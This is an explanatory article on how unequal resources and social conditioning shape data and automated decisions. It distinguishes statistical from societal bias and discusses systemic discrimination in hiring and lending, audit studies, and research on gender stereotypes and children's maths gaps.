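# How unequal resources and social conditioning bias data and automated decisions

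## What is societal bias, and how does it differ from faulty data?

Employers, banks, hospitals and courts use statistical models to help decide who is hired, who gets a loan, who needs extra care and who stays in jail before trial. These models use records about people who have already had very unequal schooling, wealth, health care and treatment by others. When the resulting decisions favour one group, critics often call the data "biased".

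"Bias" can refer to two problems with different causes and remedies. Statistical bias is a systematic mismatch between the data and the world as it is, which arises when whoever gathered the data missed part of the population or measured some people less accurately than others. Societal bias is objectionable social structure that appears even in accurate, representative data. A database with no statistical bias can therefore still contain a great deal of societal bias, which more careful measurement would not remove. Both terms imply that something has gone wrong, whereas "disparity" means a difference in outcomes between groups, with no judgement about its cause or fairness.

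### From past files to a hiring decision

Suppose a company wants to hire salespeople and has files on several hundred people it hired in earlier years. Each file contains the person's school grades, months of internship, and sales test result. These are features, the information a model uses to make predictions. Each file also contains a label, the recorded outcome the company wants to predict, such as whether the person met the sales target in their second year.

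Training is the search for a rule, called the model, that links features to labels with as little error as possible across the old files. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes how developers keep some of the files out of training so that they can check the model on cases that weren't used to build it.

A new applicant has features but no label yet. The model uses the features to compute a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the applicant will meet the target. The company picks a cut-off, say 0.7, and hires everyone who scores at or above it. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020) write the score as ψ(v), an estimate of P(Y = 1 | V = v), where v is a person's features and Y is the outcome. The company hires whenever ψ(v) ≥ c, where c is the cut-off.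 The best cut-off depends on how much the company loses by hiring a bad applicant and by turning away a good one.

This calculation doesn't take into account why a feature predicts the label. If people with long internships sold more in the past, the model gives weight to internships, whether the internships taught them to sell or only showed that their parents could support them. The label also needs scrutiny, because no file directly records whether someone is a good employee. The company instead uses a proxy, which is a recorded quantity, such as sales closed or a manager's rating, that stands in for what it wants to measure.

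### Two steps down from an ideal

Mitchell and colleagues distinguish two kinds of bias in data. Societal bias is the gap between the world as it should and could be and the world as it is. Statistical bias is a further gap, between the world as it is and the world according to the data.

Statistical bias comes from poor sampling or poor measurement. Sampling is poor when the people in the data differ from the people the model will be used to assess. Measurement errors are most serious when they are larger for one group than another. For example, some credit records count only loans from formal banks. People in immigrant communities have historically borrowed more through informal channels, so these records understate how reliably they repaid their loans.

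The two kinds of bias can overlap. If racist policing leads officers to arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, then arrests are a distorted measure of crime, and the distortion has a social cause. Mitchell and colleagues then suppose that someone could measure crime perfectly. The data would be free of statistical bias but still biased in the moral sense, because both crime rates and a society's choice of what to define as a crime reflect social conditions.

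People who miss this distinction can choose the wrong remedy. Suresh and Guttag tell a story about an engineer who finds that her smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's. She collects many more pictures of women, and the gap shrinks. Her co-worker has a model that predicts which job candidates are suitable, trained on ratings by human assessors, and it seldom picks women. He also adds many more women to his data, but nothing changes. The extra data helped her because she had too few pictures of women, whereas his problem was the label. He was using the assessors' ratings as a stand-in for actual qualification, so adding more ratings of the same sort repeated the fault.

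Both of those faults are statistical. If the co-worker had a perfect measure of qualification but women in his field had had fewer chances to become qualified, the model would still pick them less often, and its judgments of who was qualified would be correct. Suresh and Guttag call this "historical bias" and say that it exists even with perfect sampling and measurement. Their example is an image search for "CEO". In 2018 women led 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. A page of results with 5% women would have been accurate, but someone still had to decide whether it should be shown. Google changed its results to include more women.

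Researchers use "bias" both for a model's departure from the real world and for its departure from an ideal one. Choi, Choi and Jang (2026) compare the two definitions in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*. If a model predicts lower educational attainment for people from developing countries, and statistics confirm the prediction, the model is unbiased by the first definition but biased by the second, because the reality it matches is unequal. Most machine learning research, they say, measures against the ideal. To test how language models portray the permanent members of the UN Security Council, they choose the real world instead, and compare the models' answers with how the countries voted. Either choice can be sensible, but a claim that a model "is unbiased" means little unless the reader knows which standard was used.

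### Two applicants with the same potential

The two-step picture does not show how a social condition ends up in one person's file. For that a finer model helps. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, separated the qualities on which a decision-maker would like to decide, which nobody can observe directly, from the observations that stand in for them and from the decisions that follow. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, a paper on when groups ought to receive favourable decisions at equal rates, added an earlier stage. Their version has four:

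1. Potential: what a person could become, fixed at conception.
2. Realised ability: what the person can actually do when the decision comes.
3. Observed record: grades, test results, a CV.
4. Decision: what the company predicts and does on the strength of the record.

Something can push groups apart at each passage from one stage to the next. Between potential and ability lies what Hertweck and colleagues call life's bias: whatever makes groups with equal innate potential differ in the abilities they come to have, such as the quality of their schools or their parents' income and connections. Between ability and record lies measurement bias, which is the statistical bias of the two-step picture under another name. Between record and decision lies direct discrimination, different treatment because of group membership with everything else about the person held fixed. (Systemic discrimination,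 a disparity between equally qualified people that earlier or parallel decisions have produced through their other characteristics, cuts across the stages.)

Suppose two applicants, Ruth and Nadia, have the same potential for sales work. Their circumstances are based on Hertweck and colleagues, who describe a group with less money whose members more often work odd jobs while others take unpaid internships. Ruth's parents pay her rent through two internships, where she learns to sell, while Nadia stacks shelves. By the time they apply, Ruth's selling ability is 80 on an invented scale of 100, and Nadia's is 60. The company's test measures both perfectly. The model turns the results into scores of 0.8 and 0.6, and the company hires Ruth because only her score is above the cut-off of 0.7.

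The test accurately measured what Nadia could do, her score was a fair estimate of how she would perform, and an applicant from Ruth's group with a 60 would also have been rejected. The record still reflects the inequality between the two women, because their abilities were already unequal when they were recorded. If it was unjust that money decided who could learn the trade, the record carries societal bias even though it contains no errors.

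Now suppose Nadia's file is the same but her history is different. She learned to sell in a relative's shop and is as good as Ruth, but the test suits people with Ruth's schooling, so she still scores 60.

| | Potential | Realised ability | Record | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | equal | 80 | 80 | hired |
| Nadia, after odd jobs | equal | 60 | 60 | rejected |
| Nadia, with a faulty test | equal | 80 | 60 | rejected |

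The company sees only the recorded score, so it cannot tell whether Nadia lacked training or the test misjudged her, and neither can anyone who trains a model on its files. Telling the two apart requires outside evidence, such as how well people who scored 60 sell once hired, or what schooling and work the applicants had. The two cases also differ in their remedies and in the company's incentives. A better test gets Nadia the job if she was misjudged but does nothing for her if she lacked training. The company loses good salespeople through a faulty test but not through an accurate one, so even an employer with no interest in fairness has a reason to repair a faulty test.

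The same ambiguity arises in lending. Hertweck and colleagues use a hypothetical case from the computer scientist Reuben Binns, in which credit histories show women repaying less often than men. Lenders may have quietly allowed men more delays, giving equally good payers different histories, which would be measurement bias. Or more of the women may have been single parents who actually found repayment harder, which would be life's bias.

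The legal scholar Deborah Hellman makes a similar distinction in her work on ethics. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) separates injustice that makes data inaccurate, as when sexist managers underrate women who work equally well, from injustice that produces the traits that accurate data record. For example, a woman whose partner abuses her faces a higher risk of dying in the coming year, so a life insurer that prices by risk alone charges her more. The insurer has judged her risk correctly, but Hellman thinks it has a moral reason not to add a financial harm to the violence, though other reasons may outweigh it. She also expects accuracy problems to decline as data collection improves, so a growing share of the remaining problems would involve accurate data. In the published version, Hellman (2023) writes that better accuracy will not mitigate this kind of unfairness.

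### An old idea with too many names

The idea that computer systems can absorb bias from society is older than modern machine learning. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum sorted bias by origin into three categories, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* summarises. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions, practices and attitudes, technical bias comes from technical constraints, and emergent bias arises once people use a system in the real world. At the sales company, the link between family money and internships would be a preexisting bias. A program that could not read foreign diplomas would add a technical bias, and a test designed for shop staff might develop an emergent one if the company later used it to pick telephone sellers.

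The concept of societal bias grew out of the broader concept of preexisting bias, which also includes individual prejudice, such as that of a manager who writes unfair ratings. Those ratings make the data wrong. The encyclopedia therefore puts accurate data about an unjust world under a separate heading from measurement error and unrepresentative samples. Legal writing makes the same distinction. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) notes that a model correctly trained on representative data can still disproportionately burden one group because of inequalities embedded in society.

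Researchers have never settled on terms for these biases. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) lists social bias, life bias and structural bias as alternative names for historical bias, but Friedler and colleagues had earlier used "structural bias" to mean nearly the opposite, a distortion between real qualities and observations of them. Some scholars would drop the word "bias" altogether. Abeba Birhane's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports their objection that "algorithmic bias" is too abstract and makes racism or misogyny sound like an accidental side effect of technology. The objection is strongest when "bias" is used without specifying whether the fault lies in the measurement or in the society being measured.

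### Who decides how the world should be?

The two-step picture is weakest in its idea of the world as it should and could be, which, as Hertweck and colleagues point out, Mitchell and colleagues never define. Deciding what the world should be requires a moral standard, and deciding what it could be requires a judgement about what institutions are able to change. Two people may therefore agree on every figure in a dataset and everything that caused those figures, yet disagree about whether the dataset contains societal bias.

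Hertweck and colleagues postpone that disagreement by starting from potential, which describes people without saying how the world ought to treat them. Life's bias is then a matter of cause and effect, and whether it is unjust is a separate question. They doubt that it is always unjust. On one view in moral philosophy, parents who read bedtime stories to their children do nothing unjust, even if the children score higher on intelligence tests as a result. If the habit is more common in some cultures than in others, the resulting difference in test scores between groups is life's bias but, on this view, not an injustice.

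Their other example is a health service that spends more on testing and treating one population because a genetic disease is more common in it. This extra care counts as life's bias because it would have opened a gap between populations if they had all started out equal. But they did not start out equal, and the spending narrows a gap that the people who suffer from it are not responsible for. In this case, the world as it should be arguably requires life's bias.

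Hertweck and colleagues see a problem with using personal choice to justify differences between groups. Two individuals may well end up in different positions because they chose differently, but when a whole group tends to choose differently from another with the same potential, something outside the individuals has presumably shaped their choices.

Theories of justice also disagree about which inequalities are unjust. Luck egalitarians hold that inequalities are unjust when people are not responsible for them, which includes inequalities due to inborn talent. John Rawls accepted inequalities that reflect talent and motivation, as long as the social class people are born into does not influence them and the institutions that produce them give the least advantaged the best possible prospects. In many real cases the theories agree. Hertweck and colleagues judge present American society very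 unjust by both, and Nadia's missed internship, which depended on her parents' money, would be hard to defend under either. Even then, whether the company should respond by hiring from both groups at equal rates is a separate moral question.

Starting from potential has its own drawback, because nobody can observe potential. Rawls himself held that native endowments cannot develop apart from social conditions, and social influence begins in the womb, so circumstances have already shaped any ability that a researcher can test. Equal potential between groups is therefore an assumption that people bring to the data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* makes this assumption explicit. It defines historical bias as a dependence on group membership that "in principle" should not exist, and makes the presence of that bias conditional on the premise that all groups begin with the same potential.

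## How does unequal access to resources change what people can show?

Schools, employers and hospitals can record much of what people do with their potential but not the potential itself, and what people do with it varies with their resources. A school essay's score, for example, reflects both what a pupil has to say and how well the pupil has learned to say it. In *Content vs. Form*, Kunievsky and Pertusi (2026) tried to separate the two, using a public collection of nearly 26,000 persuasive essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12, which trained raters had scored from 1 to 6. For about 20,800 of the essays, the collection also records whether the pupil was eligible for federal assistance. By that measure, pupils from better-off homes scored 0.67 points higher on average.

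To find the source of the gap, Kunievsky and Pertusi asked a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to rewrite every essay several times, changing the wording and grammar but keeping the argument. They also trained statistical models to imitate the human raters, one for each group of pupils, and used them to score the rewrites. Once all the essays are in much the same style, any remaining gap should come from content. By this estimate, content explains 69% of the gap, style 26%, and differences in how raters scored the two groups 5%. Style's share grew from about a quarter in grade 6 to over 40% in grade 11.

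The split depends on the rewrites leaving the arguments unchanged. If the language model repaired weak reasoning, and poorer pupils' essays had more of it, the true share of content is larger than 69%. Kunievsky and Pertusi also present the split as a description, so it doesn't show how much scores would rise with better schooling. Still, proofreading seems unable to close most of the gap, since polishing the poorer pupils' essays raised their predicted scores but left them well behind.

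The size of a gap also depends on which records are used. *Making the Elite* (2022), a study of Indian college students and the top jobs they compete for, found that castes differed by about 0.6 standard deviations on college entrance exams. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread, and with a gap this size, roughly 73% of the higher-scoring group would beat the other group's average. On national school exams in grades 10 and 12, the differences were modest and could have been due to chance, probably because those exams don't separate the very best students from the merely good. An employer who saw only the school exam scores would think the groups were almost equally prepared. All of these students had already been admitted to college, so neither set of results measures the difference between castes in the general population.

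Health also depends on resources. Phelan and Link (2015), in *Is Racism a Fundamental Cause of Inequalities in Health?*, build on their earlier proposal that socioeconomic status is a fundamental cause of health inequality. Under this proposal, people with money, knowledge and connections are better able to avoid or treat whatever the main dangers of their time are. A child who misses school through illness then takes the next exam having learned less, and later applies for a first job with that exam result.

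### How disadvantages add up

Gunnar Myrdal, a Swedish economist, made chains of this kind central to *An American Dilemma*, his 1944 study of race in the United States. He argued that white prejudice kept Black Americans' living standards, health and education low, and that these low standards then reinforced the prejudice. He called this the principle of cumulation, or the vicious circle. Living standards, health and education also affect one another. More employment raises family income, which improves nutrition and health, while a better education improves the chance of a well-paid job, which pays for more education.

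Myrdal saw no sense in looking for one basic cause, economic or otherwise, in such a system. He was still optimistic, because a circle that spreads harm can also spread improvement, and in *An American Dilemma* he expected reforms to achieve more than their cost would suggest. How much more depends on how strongly each improvement leads to the next. Suppose a reform raises living standards by 1 unit, the resulting fall in prejudice raises them by another half, the next round by a quarter, and so on. The gains add up to 2. If each round adds only a tenth as much as the one before, they add up to about 1.11, so the circle adds little to the original reform. Myrdal thought the links were strong, but he presented them as hypotheses.

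Sixty years later there was still little evidence on the point. The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) describes how disadvantage can accumulate as it passes from parents to children, from one part of life to another (such as school to work), or from step to step within the same part. Few researchers had measured any of this, and the report's panel made it a priority for future work. *What Makes Systemic Discrimination, "Systemic?"* (2024) develops the theory by turning Myrdal's hope into a choice between two strategies. A reformer who finds a mechanism that amplifies an inequity can either disrupt the mechanism or use it to amplify a remedy.

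Disadvantages can accumulate even without a vicious circle. In a hypothetical series of five hurdles, from getting into a good school to earning a first promotion, 90% of one group and 80% of another might clear each one they reach. After the fifth, 59% of the first group and 33% of the second would remain. A ten-point difference in pass rates at each hurdle would thus produce a 26-point gap by the end.

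This is a problem for audit studies, the standard method of detecting discrimination, in which researchers send employers or lenders matched applications that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's name. As *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) points out, an audit covers one episode, such as a single job search or credit application, and misses what builds up over a lifetime. It also can't cover jobs that people get through friends without ever seeing them advertised.

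### Griggs and the parts of discrimination

*Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022; published 2025) uses a court case to illustrate its definition of what earlier steps contribute to a later decision. Duke Power, an American electricity company, required employees to have a high school diploma to transfer to other jobs in the company. Many Black employees could do those jobs but had no diploma, partly because of discrimination in secondary schools. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled the requirement discriminatory because a diploma had no bearing on whether someone could do the work. The company applied the same rule to everybody, so a Black and a white employee with the same schooling had the same chance of a transfer. A study comparing people with equal schooling would therefore have missed the discrimination.

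Bohren and colleagues write a decision as A(g, s), where g is the person's group and s is the signal, meaning everything else the decision-maker sees. Direct discrimination is A(w, s) − A(b, s), the difference in treatment between a white and a Black person with the same signal. Total discrimination, Δ, is the average difference in treatment between white and Black people with the same qualification, y⁰. Systemic discrimination, δ, is the difference that would remain if both groups faced the same decision rule and only their signals differed. With τ for the average direct part:

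Δ(y⁰) = τ(y⁰) + δ(y⁰)

*Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) distinguishes total discrimination, measured by comparing people before anyone has seen their signals, from direct discrimination, measured by comparing them afterwards.

Suppose 100 white and 100 Black workers could all do the better job, but only 80 of the white workers and 50 of the Black workers have diplomas. If the company transfers 90% of diploma holders, whatever their race, 72 white and 45 Black workers move up, and the whole gap of 27 is systemic. If it still transfers 90% of the white diploma holders but only 80% of the Black ones, 40 Black workers move up, the total gap is 32, and some of it is direct.

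The amount of direct discrimination depends on which group's diploma rate is used. Treating the 50 Black workers who have diplomas ten percentage points worse means 5 lost transfers, which leaves 27 as systemic. If Black workers had held diplomas as often as white workers, 8 of them would have lost a transfer through the same treatment, which leaves 24. Both calculations are correct, and Bohren and colleagues also use the average of the two.

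*Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2024), a later manuscript of the paper, gives redlining as another example. American mortgage lenders preferred borrowers from mostly white neighbourhoods to equally creditworthy borrowers from mostly Black ones. On its face the policy concerned only places, but like Duke Power's diploma requirement, it put Black applicants at a disadvantage.

Systemic discrimination can arise in two ways, and Nadia, the rejected sales applicant, could have met with either. It is informational when people who would do the job equally well send different signals. The diplomas at Duke Power are one case, and the sales test that underrated Nadia would be another if discrimination lay behind its design. It is technological when people who started out equal have come to differ in what they can actually do, because one group got less training or worse schooling.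 (Economists use "technology" for whatever turns inputs into output.)

If Nadia had lacked training because her parents had little money, her case would be one of technological systemic discrimination only if discrimination elsewhere explained the lack of money or training. In the 2024 manuscript, Bohren and colleagues put differences that arise outside the system under study in a separate category. Their concept is therefore narrower than life's bias, which covers causes of every kind.

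An employer who knows that a signal understates the ability of one group can adjust it upward. That doesn't help when the signal is less precise for one group, as with a short credit history. Decision-makers then need more information about the people in that group, or must ignore some of what they know about everyone else.

All these quantities change with the choice of y⁰. Bohren and colleagues show this with an imaginary clinic, where a nurse records each patient's history and a doctor then decides whether to recommend a test for bowel cancer. One economist gives white and Black patients identical files and finds that the doctor slightly favours Black patients. A second has the patients tell the nurse identical histories and finds that the doctor slightly favours white patients, because the nurse describes white patients' histories as more serious. A third compares patients with the same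 cancer status and finds that the doctor strongly favours white patients, because Black patients less often know whether a parent had the disease, as their families have had less contact with doctors.

The three economists measured the same clinic correctly. The doctor even seems to be partly making up for the nurse's bias.

### The iterated audit

An ordinary audit yields only the direct part. To measure the systemic part as well, Bohren and colleagues add another set of applications, a design they call an iterated audit. For the 2023 version they recruited 208 managers who were looking for staff and had experience of entry-level hiring, and prepared three sets of six résumés:

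- Set A had white-sounding names, and two of the six résumés listed entry-level work experience.
- Set B had Black-sounding names and was otherwise the same as set A.
- Set C had Black-sounding names, and only one of the six résumés listed experience.

The numbers came from a 2003 audit by the sociologist Devah Pager, in which 34% of white applicants for entry-level jobs advanced in the hiring process, compared with 14% of equally qualified Black applicants. Set C resembles the record Black applicants have after such a round of hiring, and set B resembles the record they would have if employers had treated them like white applicants. The managers, who already knew about Pager's results, each rated four résumés from 1 to 10 for how likely they were to hire the person. They had a reason to answer honestly because the researchers could use the ratings to refer real applicants to them.

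Set C scored 0.46 points below set A, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Sets A and B differed by less than 0.08, which could easily be chance. The gap between sets B and C, which had similar names and differed only in work experience, was 0.39. So nearly all of the total gap was systemic, even though the managers knew that earlier discrimination had probably caused the missing experience.

The size of that systemic part is less certain than its direction. It is statistically significant only by a lenient standard, and it is surprisingly large. Sets B and C differ in one résumé out of six, so a difference of 0.39 in the average implies that a single line of experience added more than two points out of ten. Reading about Pager's study may also have made the managers more cautious, which would make the direct part look smaller than it is in ordinary hiring.

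Another experiment in the 2023 version tested whether people can correct a biased signal when they know exactly how it is biased. The researchers randomly assigned workers to group *a* or group *b* and had them count zeroes in tables. Other participants, the recommenders, guessed how many tables each worker had solved, using a noisy score that was on average one point too high for group *a* and one point too low for group *b*. Recommenders knew about this bias and could earn money for a correct guess. Those who couldn't see a worker's group rated members of group *b* 0.85 points below equally productive members of group *a*. Those who could see it still rated them 0.46 points lower.

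A third set of participants saw only the guesses of recommenders who had not known which group each worker belonged to. Telling these participants the workers' groups made no significant difference to their ratings, and group *b* stayed about a point behind. Knowing about a bias seems to help little once the bias has passed through someone else's judgement.

The journal version of *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2025) relies on two newer experiments, whose numbers are in the October 2024 manuscript. In the first, the researchers sent applications from fictitious people to automotive firms, a sector where an earlier study had found especially large racial gaps in call-backs. Some applicants had no work experience and others had one line of it.

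| | White-sounding name | Black-sounding name | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience | 25.6% called back | 13.2% called back | 12.4 points |
| One line of experience | 31% called back | 27% called back | 4 points |

Experience raised the call-back rate by about 14 percentage points for Black applicants and about 5 for white applicants. A first job therefore seems to have helped Black applicants more, and they were also less likely to get one. However, the difference between the two increases is only weakly significant.

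How much this affects a second round of hiring depends on how many jobs are open. Bohren and colleagues surveyed 107 hiring managers, who estimated that 55% of call-backs to inexperienced applicants lead to an offer. The researchers also counted local openings and found that the median area had eight. A rough calculation with these figures assumes that the outcome of each application is independent. With one opening, a white applicant without experience has about a 14% chance of getting a first job, and a Black applicant about 7%. With eight openings, the chances are about 70% and 45%. With fifty, both are almost certain to find a job.

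The gap in experience is therefore widest in middling job markets. Bohren and colleagues find the same pattern with a fuller method. In the median area, systemic discrimination made up nearly half of total discrimination in the second round, so an audit of only experienced applicants would have missed that share. The share may differ in industries with smaller initial gaps.

Their other experiment concerned women applying for jobs in science and technology. The researchers gave a language model identical résumés under male and female names and asked for recommendation letters. The letters for men emphasized independence and leadership more. For example, the model wrote that one man "independently spearheaded" projects and that a woman with the same résumé "reliably developed" software. Then 296 hiring managers judged applications in three sets: men with letters written for men, women with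 those same letters but with the names and pronouns changed, and women with letters written for women.

The last set did worse than the first by 28.6% of a standard deviation in the likelihood of going through to the next stage, and by 31.4% in expected wage. Changing only the name and pronouns made no significant difference. Swapping the letter while keeping a woman's name lowered the likelihood by 26.6% of a standard deviation and the wage by 42.7%. (The wage effect of the letter is larger than the total because, with equal letters, managers offered the women slightly more.)

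Bohren and colleagues used machine-written letters because human referees describe people with different records, which makes the effect of tone hard to isolate. Their experiment measures how such differences in language affect an applicant, but not how often human referees write that way. Hirtle and Kovner (2024), in *Demographic Differences in Letters of Recommendation for Economics Ph.D. Students*, read the letters for more than 2,200 economics and finance graduates. Letters for women and for Black or Hispanic candidates were weaker in some respects, and those for Asian candidates were less positive overall. Graduates with better letters got better first jobs, and the link appears to be causal. Hochleitner, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *How Tinted Are Your Glasses?*, also studied economists and found that women received fewer letters praising ability and more praising hard work.

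In *Organized Dogmatism Controls the Message about Gender Bias in the Academy*, Ceci and Williams (2026) argue that larger studies do not support the usual claims of bias against women in academic letters and hiring. Hirtle and Kovner's sample is not small, but it covers only one profession.

*Getting a Foot in the Door* (Park and Oh, 2025) pooled 37 American hiring audits with 243,202 fictitious applications and found no significant gender discrimination overall, though results varied by occupation. This is consistent with the letter experiment, because an audit that gives men and women identical application materials cannot detect bias in how other people write those materials.

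### What should a comparison hold fixed?

Many labour economists would locate the problem earlier in life, in "premarket factors", the skills people have before they start work. Derek Neal and William Johnson's 1996 study is a leading example of this research. Much of a wage gap between groups can disappear when researchers compare workers who had the same skills before starting work. If so, employers are mostly paying for skill differences that existed before they hired anyone. The remedy then belongs in schools and early childhood, because requiring employers to ignore these differences would leave people's skills as unequal as before. Studying premarket factors also helps researchers avoid the error of attributing every raw gap to discrimination by whoever made the last decision.

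But the labour market may still be partly responsible, because people may learn less when they expect employers to reward them less. In a further experiment in the 2023 version, participants chose how much effort to put into a task that two companies would pay for. Those who expected the first company to underpay their group did less work, so they also earned less from the second company, even though it treated everyone alike. A researcher who held effort fixed would correctly find that the second company did not discriminate, but would miss the first company's effect on effort.

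Economists call a characteristic a "bad control" when an analysis holds it fixed even though discrimination has affected it. In 1986, the economist Glen Cain described one model that controls for all productive characteristics and another that uses the raw gap, and so treats any difference in those characteristics as the result of premarket discrimination. Bohren and colleagues object that the raw gap can also include differences that discrimination did not cause, and they propose choosing y⁰ to pick a point between the two models.

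The choice of comparison can reverse a result. Recommenders who knew each worker's group rated group *b* 0.46 points lower than equally productive workers from the other group, but 0.66 points higher than workers from that group with the same score. Someone who saw only the second figure would report reverse discrimination. Bohren and colleagues call that conclusion misleading because the extra points made up for only part of a known penalty, though it still accurately describes how the recommenders treated two people with the same score.

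Disputes about lending take the same form. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes lending studies whose results looked encouraging when researchers held credit scores and debt levels fixed. The journalist Michael Hobbes mocked the studies for removing every other racist system and then finding no racism. Both sides can accept the figures. Holding credit scores fixed is the right way to test whether a loan officer treats similar applications differently, but it doesn't measure the total effect of discrimination on a group's access to loans.

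American law often takes a middle position. Bohren and colleagues note that comparing people of equal productivity matches the legal idea of disparate impact. This doctrine forbids some rules that burden one group but allows those a business needs. Duke Power lost because its diploma requirement did not show who could do the work. An employer whose test accurately measures a necessary skill has a much stronger case, even if unequal schools produced the differences in skill.

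How much of the gap in essay scores counts against the marking depends on the question being asked. If a school wants to reward reasoning, it should compare pupils whose content is equally good, and the 31% of the gap that comes from style and scoring, about 0.2 points, counts against the marking. If it wants to reward finished writing, style is part of the qualification, and only the 5% that comes from scoring counts. If the question is how pupils would have written after equal schooling, neither content nor style can be held fixed, because schooling shapes both.

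## How does social conditioning shape choices and judgements?

Two pupils with equally good schools and equally rich parents can still end up with different records if the people around them expect different things of them. Social conditioning is the process by which people learn, from family, school, media and the roles they see others fill, what society expects of their group. These expectations influence which school subjects, degrees and jobs people choose. They also influence how others who have learned the same expectations mark their essays, rate their work or write their letters of recommendation. Choices change what people do, so even a perfectly accurate record shows their effect, whereas a judgement can change the record of someone who did nothing differently.

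Much of the research concerns gender and draws on social role theory, which the psychologist Alice Eagly developed in the 1980s. When most people who look after children are women and most who run companies are men, observers tend to conclude that women are caring and men assertive by nature, although the roles themselves call for those traits. People then expect women and men to behave accordingly, approve of those who do, and make life harder for those who don't. Many also come to see themselves this way and prepare for the roles that seem to suit them, so their children grow up seeing much the same division of work.

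Eagly and Valerie Steffen tested the first step in *Gender Stereotypes Stem from the Distribution of Women and Men into Social Roles* (1984) by asking people to rate an imaginary man or woman. Raters judged male and female homemakers to be about equally caring. If the theory is right, stereotypes should also change as roles change, and they partly have. Zhao, Setoh and colleagues point out in *The acquisition of the gender‐brilliance stereotype* (2022) that Americans have moved towards seeing women and men as equally competent, but still associate brilliance, meaning exceptional intellectual ability, with men.

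### Who is "really, really smart"?

Children seem to start associating brilliance with men soon after they start school. In *Gender stereotypes about intellectual ability emerge early and influence children's interests* (2017), Lin Bian, Sarah-Jane Leslie and Andrei Cimpian told 96 American children aged five to seven about a "really, really smart" person and asked them to guess which of several pictured adults it was. At five, girls chose their own gender about as often as boys chose theirs, but at six and seven girls did so less often.

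The researchers then described two unfamiliar games to 64 children aged six and seven. They said one was for children who are really smart and the other for children who try really hard. Girls were less interested than boys in the first game but not in the second. The sample was small and the choice had no consequences, so the study shows how early such beliefs can steer interest but not how much they affect careers.

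Later studies support the main finding, with exceptions. Zhao and colleagues describe a replication with five- and six-year-olds in another part of the United States, in which the six-year-olds favoured men when the pictures showed white adults but more often chose women when they showed Black adults. *Gender stereotypes about intellectual ability in Japanese children* (Okanda, Meng and colleagues, 2022) reports mixed results with photographs, but with stick figures the stereotype appeared from the age of seven.

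Zhao and colleagues used reaction times to measure how closely 731 Chinese Singaporeans, adults and children aged 8 to 12, associated men with genius. Adults and children both made the association. It was stronger in older children and in those whose parents also made it, though parents and children may have absorbed it from the same surroundings. Girls do better than boys in Singapore's main primary school exam, so the association is hard to explain by the idea that children infer brilliance from school results.

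### The gender-equality paradox

Gijsbert Stoet and David Geary reported in *The Gender-Equality Paradox in Science, Technology, Engineering, and Mathematics Education* (2018) that women were less likely, relative to men, to take degrees in these subjects in countries that scored higher on an index of gender equality. This is the opposite of what one might expect if conditioning steers adult choices, because men and women would then choose more alike where they have more equal rights and opportunities.

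Stoet and Geary also had test results for about 470,000 adolescents. Girls did as well as or better than boys in science in two out of three countries, but a girl's best subject was more often reading. Stoet and Geary suggested that students in rich, equal countries are freer to follow their strengths and interests, while students elsewhere feel more pressure to choose a degree that pays. On this view, students' choices reflect their preferences more closely in rich, equal countries.

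In *Is There a Gender-Equality Paradox in Science, Technology, Engineering, and Math (STEM)?* (2020), Sarah Richardson and colleagues explain that they could not reproduce the figures from the published description. Stoet and Geary issued a correction. They had used a measure of propensity rather than women's share of science and technology graduates. This measure compares the percentage of women graduates who choose these subjects with the percentage of men who do.

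The two measures can differ considerably. Suppose 600 women and 400 men graduate in a country, and 10% of the women and 30% of the men choose science or technology. Women then make up 60 of the 180 graduates in these subjects, or 33%. The propensity measure is 10/(10 + 30), or 25%, because it doesn't account for the larger number of women at university. Either measure is defensible, but Richardson and colleagues found that the paradox depended on which measures of participation and equality they chose.

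Thomas Breda and colleagues accepted the pattern but disputed the explanation. In *Gender stereotypes can explain the gender-equality paradox* (2020), they used 300,000 fifteen-year-olds' attitudes to maths to estimate how far students in each of 64 countries had absorbed the idea that maths is for boys. The stereotype was stronger in richer and more equal countries, and differences in its strength could account for the whole paradox. Breda and colleagues think equal rights change gender norms without removing them.

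An equality index typically counts things like women's pay, schooling and seats in parliament, but not what children learn about boys and girls. A high score is therefore no evidence that conditioning is weak, and the paradox is a poor test of preference against conditioning. Breda and colleagues' evidence has a similar weakness, because they infer the stereotype from students' attitudes, which someone who believes that girls simply like maths less could read as preferences.

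### A gap that opens in four months

Evidence from younger children avoids some of these problems. *Rapid emergence of a maths gender gap in first grade* (Martinot, Colnet and colleagues, 2025) analysed tests taken by 2,653,082 French children, nearly everyone of normal school age in four successive years. Among those who started school in 2018, girls were ahead in maths by a trivial 0.02 standard deviations on entry. Boys led by 0.05 after four months and by 0.22 after a year. A lead of that size means about 59% of boys scored above the average girl. The difference was much larger at the top, with 2.33 boys for every girl in the best 5%.

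Age does not seem to cause the gap between boys and girls. French children start school in the year they turn six, so a child born in late December starts a year before one born days later in January. When children on both sides of this cutoff took tests in the same weeks, the gap was much smaller among those just starting school than among those who had already had a year of it. The gap also grew less during the school closures of 2020. When Martinot and colleagues matched boys and girls on entry results, age and social background, the boys still pulled ahead.

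The gap appeared in private and state schools, in Montessori classes, and in families with single parents or same-sex couples, so it is hard to blame any one kind of home. As in the international comparisons, the gap was larger where people were better off. It was 0.32 in richer families and 0.26 in poorer ones, and 0.35 where both parents had scientific jobs. Stoet and Geary's economic explanation can hardly apply to six-year-olds, because they are not considering salaries.

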